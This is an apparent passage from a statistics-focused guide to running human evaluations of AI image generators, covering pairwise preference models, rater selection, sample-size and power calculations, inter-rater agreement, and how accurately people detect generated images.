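$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{s_i}{s_i+s_j}.$$

Suppose people compare three generators, A, B and C, and make 100 choices for each pair. A beats B 60 times, B beats C 60 times, and A beats C 80 times, so A has 140 wins in total, B has 100 and C has 60. Fitting the model means finding strengths that reproduce these totals. Only the ratios between strengths matter, so we can set B's to 1, which makes A's 1.78 and C's 0.56.

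| Pair | Actual wins for the first | Wins according to the model |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60 | 64 |
| B against C | 60 | 64 |
| A against C | 80 | 76 |

The model predicts 64 + 76 = 140 wins for A, which matches the observed total, although its prediction for each individual result is off by four. Elo ratings, which public voting sites use, put such strengths on a logarithmic scale. A ratio of 1.78 corresponds to $400\log_{10}1.78$, or 100 points, so A is 100 points ahead of B and B is 100 ahead of C.

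The model can also save work because raters don't have to compare every pair. If nobody had compared A with C, the other two results would imply strengths in the ratio 2.25 to 1, and a 69% chance that A wins. In principle, 11 well-chosen pairs are enough to rank twelve models, though a few extra pairs help catch mistakes.

A single strength can't describe every pattern of taste. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 60 to 40, all three get the same strength, which implies a 50% win rate for every pair. Researchers should therefore publish the individual results along with the ranking.

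### Choosing raters and images

The choice of participants can affect results more than the difference between two similar models. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, had 1,664 volunteers judge portraits as real or generated. Those on computers were right 3.65 percentage points more often than those on phones. Among phone users, accuracy fell by about 0.6 points per year of age, so two groups of phone users whose average ages differ by ten years could score about six points apart on the same images. Participants chose their own device, so the gap between devices may partly reflect differences between the people who use them.

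Having the same people judge both models removes this problem. If that would make the sessions too long, researchers should assign people to models at random. Screening also helps, even without requiring Mechanical Turk's "Master" status. When Otani and colleagues added only a restriction to English-speaking countries, Krippendorff's alpha for realism rose to 0.39. The median time between submissions rose from 12 to 16 seconds, which suggests the original group had been rushing.

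To compare models, researchers need random draws from each one, including failures. If one model's images are selected more carefully than another's, the comparison partly measures the selection. Kamali and colleagues selected 450 images from more than 3,000 because they wanted difficult cases. When they later tested unselected images from the same prompts, people were much more accurate, according to Kellogg Insight, a publication of Northwestern University's business school.

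Both models' images should also go through the same processing. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), people were significantly worse at detecting generated images that had been sent over the internet or re-digitised. Saving one model's output as heavily compressed files could therefore hide its flaws.

Giving both models the same prompts also helps, because it matches the content of their pictures. A one-step student model and the diffusion model it imitates often turn the same random noise into similar pictures, so researchers can compare them on nearly the same face. Raters are then less likely to choose a picture because the person in it has a nicer smile.

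Otani and colleagues tested how many prompts a study needs by repeatedly drawing smaller samples from their 1,000. With few prompts, the ranking of their four models easily changed by chance. They put the number needed for a stable ranking at more than 100 in one part of the paper and more than 500 in another. The number depends on how close the models are, but many of the papers they reviewed used fewer than 100 images per model. Results were also unreliable with too few ratings per image. In some small samples drawn from the 60 ratings each image received, Stable Diffusion beat real photographs.

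### Thirty raters and ten pairs of collages

*One-Step Offline Distillation of Diffusion-based Models via Koopman Modeling* shows how these choices affect a result. The paper compares a diffusion model that runs its network 79 times to produce a face with a student model that runs once. The student had the worse FID, 6.54 against 2.47. Thirty people each saw the same ten slides. Each slide showed two collages of 36 faces side by side, one from each model. Participants chose the more realistic collage and were told to choose at random if the two seemed equal.

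The student won 55% of the 300 choices. The researchers concluded that people had chosen almost at random.

If the 300 choices were independent and people had no preference, the standard error would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{300}} = 0.029,$$

or 2.9 percentage points. The student's lead over 50% is 1.73 standard errors, and significance at the 5% level requires 1.96. Chance alone would put one side or the other this far ahead about 8% of the time. The result is close to the limit, since 167 wins would have been significant and the student had 165.

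The study was also too small to detect a preference of this size reliably. The number of independent judgements needed to detect a true winning share $p$ with 80% power (an 80% chance of a significant result) is about

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\times0.5+0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p-0.5}\right)^2.$$

For $p = 0.55$, the top of the fraction is 1.40 and the bottom is 0.05, so $n$ is about 780. Other shares give:

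| True winning share | Independent judgements needed |
|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 60% | 190 |
| 70% | 47 |

With 300 independent judgements, the chance of detecting a true 55% is only about 41%.

In fact, the choices were not independent. If the student's collage on one slide happened to contain a badly deformed face, most of the 30 raters probably rejected it for the same reason. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between two people's choices on the same slide, and $m$ the number of people who judge each slide. The 300 choices are then worth only

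$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{300}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. A modest $\rho$ of 0.1 gives $300/3.9 = 77$, and the standard error doubles to 5.7 points. Recruiting more people would hardly help, because with only ten slides and the same $\rho$, the standard error can never fall below 5 points. The better remedy is more images. For example, 30 people could each judge 26 pairs that nobody else sees, which gives 780 judgements without any repeated images.

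The collages may also have hidden a difference between the models. Participants said that both models' collages contained very realistic faces and noticeably flawed ones. This resembles the second row of the grid example, where two models with quite different flaw rates get almost the same result.

Failing to find a difference does not show that two models are equal. Even with 300 independent choices, the 95% interval for the student's share would run from 49% to 61%. With a standard error of 5.7 points, it runs from about 44% to 66%, so people might prefer the teacher slightly or the student strongly. A large advantage for the teacher is unlikely given the study's results, which is notable because the models differ in FID.

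To show that two models are practically equal, researchers have to state in advance the largest difference they would ignore, then show that the true difference is smaller. Suppose they would ignore any result where one model is preferred in between 45% and 55% of judgements. If people have no preference, the researchers need about 860 independent judgements for an 80% chance of showing that the models are practically equal, slightly more than they would need to detect a true preference of 55%.

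*It's Not What the Image Shows* (2026) reports such a result more carefully. The study tested whether misleading context changes how well human annotators agree about images, and in one group agreement fell by about 8 percentage points. With 50 items per condition, the study could detect only differences of about 15 points or more. The paper therefore calls the comparison "unresolved" rather than claiming that the context had no effect.

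*It Takes Two to Tango* comes closer to an adequate size. In each of its three studies, 33 people each judged 25 pairs, for 825 choices. If everyone saw the same 25 pairs and $\rho$ were 0.1, those choices would be equivalent to about 196 independent ones, enough to detect a 60% preference but not 55%. The paper's researchers could not calculate the size of the studies in the 2022 paper that introduced latent diffusion, the method behind Stable Diffusion, because they did not know how many participants there were or how many comparisons the participants made.

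### How far raters agree

Krippendorff's alpha compares how often raters disagree with how often they would disagree by chance:

$$\alpha = 1-\frac{\text{observed disagreement}}{\text{disagreement expected by chance}}.$$

Suppose two people choose between A and B, and both answers are equally common. By chance they would disagree on half of the pairs. If they disagree on 20%, alpha is $1-0.2/0.5$, or 0.6. Researchers conventionally want at least 0.667 even for tentative conclusions, according to *Autoregressive Mosaics* (2026), whose human raters also reached 0.60. The raters for *KnowVis* reached 0.717.

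A low alpha can mean that raters were careless or the question was unclear, but it can also mean that the images are hard to judge. If a generator's images were indistinguishable from photographs, careful raters would have to guess, and alpha would be close to zero. Nierula and colleagues similarly found that people disagreed most about the best faces. Attention checks and clear test images help tell the two explanations apart.

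An average over many raters can be reliable even when individual raters agree little. If the typical agreement between individual raters is $a$, the reliability of an average over $k$ raters is roughly $ka/(1+(k-1)a)$. Nierula and colleagues' study had 20 raters and an alpha of 0.301, which gives a reliability of about 0.90. With three raters and the same alpha, it would be 0.56.

Researchers should calculate alpha before discussing or removing disagreements, as *KnowVis* did. Removing disagreements also changes other results. In *Autoregressive Mosaics*, an AI judge matched people on 82.4% of the pairs where two human raters agreed and the judge had a preference, but matched single raters only 74.8% of the time.

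### Treating raters and images as samples

A developer wants to know what other people would say about other images from the same models. Both the raters and the images are therefore samples, and the analysis should allow for chance in both. For pairwise choices, one suitable model is

$$\log\frac{P_{ri}}{1-P_{ri}} = \beta+u_r+v_i,$$

where $P_{ri}$ is the chance that rater $r$ chooses the first model's image in pair $i$. The overall preference is $\beta$, the rater's personal leaning is $u_r$, and $v_i$ covers whatever makes that pair unusual. Standard software estimates how much $u$ and $v$ vary and widens the interval for $\beta$ to match.

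Nierula and colleagues included a term for each participant in their statistical model but none for each image, so their result is a better guide to how new people would judge the same 1,440 images than to how they would judge new ones.

A bootstrap like the one Zhou and colleagues used can serve the same purpose with less theory, if researchers resample the images as well as the raters. When models share prompts, each resample has to keep all the images for a prompt together. *UniGenBench++* (2025) does this for ten text-to-image models, so a difficult prompt affects all ten rankings at once.

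### Running the sessions

Kamali and colleagues included one image that was obviously generated and excluded everyone who called it real. Half of the people who click at random would pass one such check, but only about 6% would pass four. The check images should not come from the models under comparison, because excluding the people who fail could then remove those who find one of the models convincing.

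Researchers should also set their rules for excluding answers before they see the results. Kamali and colleagues left out images that people had judged correctly more than 90% of the time, which removed 68 generated images and four photographs. That suited their interest in ambiguous images, but in a comparison of two models, the same rule would remove the worst failures and so help the worse model.

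Participants' judgements change during a session. At the start of Kamali and colleagues' test, participants called 63% of the images fake, but this tendency weakened after a few images, so a few practice trials can remove much of it. Nierula and colleagues warn that people also become experts at spotting generated images over a long session. Their own participants worked in ten blocks with breaks. Showing the models' images in random order, and changing which side each model appears on, keeps learning and fatigue from favouring one model.

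How much people learn probably depends on whether they see the correct answers. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, showing people a few labelled examples raised their accuracy from 42% to 56% on generated images and from 78% to 82% on real ones.

Otani and colleagues paid five cents per task, which came to about $10 an hour because the median task took 18 seconds. Paying per task rewards speed, so researchers should time a pilot and use those times to set the rate. Otani and colleagues also limited each worker to 250 tasks, which kept a few very active people from dominating the results.

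Studies with people usually need an ethics review, even when participants only look at pictures. A local committee approved Nierula and colleagues' experiment, and Kamali and colleagues' university board found theirs exempt from further review. Text-to-image models can produce disturbing pictures that nobody has checked, so Otani and colleagues accepted only adults who had agreed to see potentially offensive content.

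### How well people still spot generated images

In recent studies, people's accuracy at spotting AI-generated images ranges from near chance to high. *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, Das's analysis for the research institute Epoch AI, reports that US adults recognise about 71% of images from early Midjourney models but only 54% from models released since 2025. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) found similar accuracy with the most realistic of several attempts by Midjourney v7. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, a larger study by Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues at Microsoft, collected about 287,000 judgements from more than 12,500 people.

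| Study | Generated images | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Das | models released since 2025 | 54% of generated images |
| Pavão | Midjourney v7, hand-picked | 54% |
| Roca and colleagues | people, landscapes and other scenes | 62% |
| *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* | everyday scenes | 69% |
| Kamali and colleagues | three generators in 2024, hand-picked | 76% of generated images, 74% of photographs |
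| Kim and Kim | ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3 portraits from July 2025 | 85% |

Kim and Kim's result is surprising because their generators are newer than those of Kamali and colleagues. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reanalyses Kim and Kim's data and reports 80.4% for ChatGPT-4o and 88.9% for Imagen 3. Many participants said the generated portraits looked like paintings, and those who did were somewhat more accurate. Kramer and colleagues edited faces from ChatGPT to match real photographs, and their participants did worse than guessing. An overall look that people have learned to recognise could explain much of the difference between the two studies, though they also differed in other ways.

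So there is no single current detection rate, and a developer can't assume that people will be guessing. The rate also depends on the content. Roca and colleagues' participants did best with portraits and worst with landscapes.

### What to ask when people are guessing

The real-or-fake question becomes very inefficient when error rates are near 50%. Telling an error rate of 48% from one of 50% takes about 9,800 independent answers per model. Showing images from the two models side by side is usually a better next step, since people may notice differences in skin or lighting that they can't see in a single image.

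Accuracy can also vary widely between images when the average is near 50%. In Pavão's study, it ranged from 26% to 87% across the 120 images, each with about 39 answers. Chance alone would produce a range of roughly 34% to 74%, so some images were easier to identify than others. Two models could have the same average error rate even if one makes an obvious mistake in every tenth picture. Reporting the share of images that most people recognise as fake would show this difference, if each image has enough raters.

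Trained raters are another option. Macdonald (2026), in *Six features can help you spot AI-generated faces*, reports that teaching people which visual cues to look for nearly doubled their accuracy in spotting generated faces. Yildirim (2026), in *Scientists Think This Is the Best Way to Detect AI Slop Imagery*, writes that some participants in this Australian National University study became almost perfect. Trained raters can still tell models apart when the public can only guess, but the result is then based on flaws that most viewers would miss.

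Researchers can also ask people to mark what is wrong. Kamali and colleagues sort flaws into five kinds:

- impossible anatomy, such as extra fingers
- an artificial style, such as waxy skin
- objects that couldn't work, such as a guitar with slack strings
- violations of physics, such as shadows in conflicting directions
- scenes that are socially or culturally implausible

Developers can learn what to fix by counting these, but not from an error rate. People have more to check in group scenes than in portraits. Among Kamali and colleagues' generated images, 16% of portraits were in the hardest tenth to identify, compared with 3% of posed groups.

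If trained people can't find flaws in difficult scenes either, a realism test will show little difference between models on that kind of image. Preference, fit to the prompt and diversity can still separate the models.

### What to report

Otani and colleagues offer a template for describing a study. Together with the problems above, it suggests this list:

- the exact question, answer options and instructions, with a picture of the screen
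- the number of images per model, how the researchers drew them, and the sampling settings, prompts, image size and file format
- the number of raters, where they came from, how the researchers screened them, and their pay and typical time per task
- the number of ratings per image and per rater, and whether everyone saw the same images
- any practice, feedback or time limits, and how the order and sides varied
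- the rules for attention checks, exclusions and ties, and whether the researchers set them in advance
- agreement between raters, calculated before removing any disagreements
- the result with an interval that allows for chance in both raters and images
- the number of comparisons and any correction for them
- the smallest difference the study could reliably have detected
- details of the ethics review
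- the individual answers and the images, where consent and licences allow

### Scores during development, people for the final comparison

A training run may produce 20 versions of a model, which form 190 pairs. Detecting a 55% preference in every pair would take about 148,000 judgements, even without a correction for multiple tests. Researchers can use an automatic score to discard most of these versions with almost no effort, since they come from one model and differ mainly in how long it has trained. The score should use a feature network that was not used in the training. Small differences in score are unreliable, so it makes sense to keep several of the best-scoring versions and look at samples from each.

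Before the main study, researchers can run a pilot with a few dozen pairs to learn whether people understand the question, how long they take and how strongly their answers to the same pair correlate. The researchers can then calculate how many pairs they need. The final comparison, between the chosen version and its strongest competitor, should use new images and new raters. If the human result contradicts the score, the researchers should report both and base any claim about what people see on the human result.
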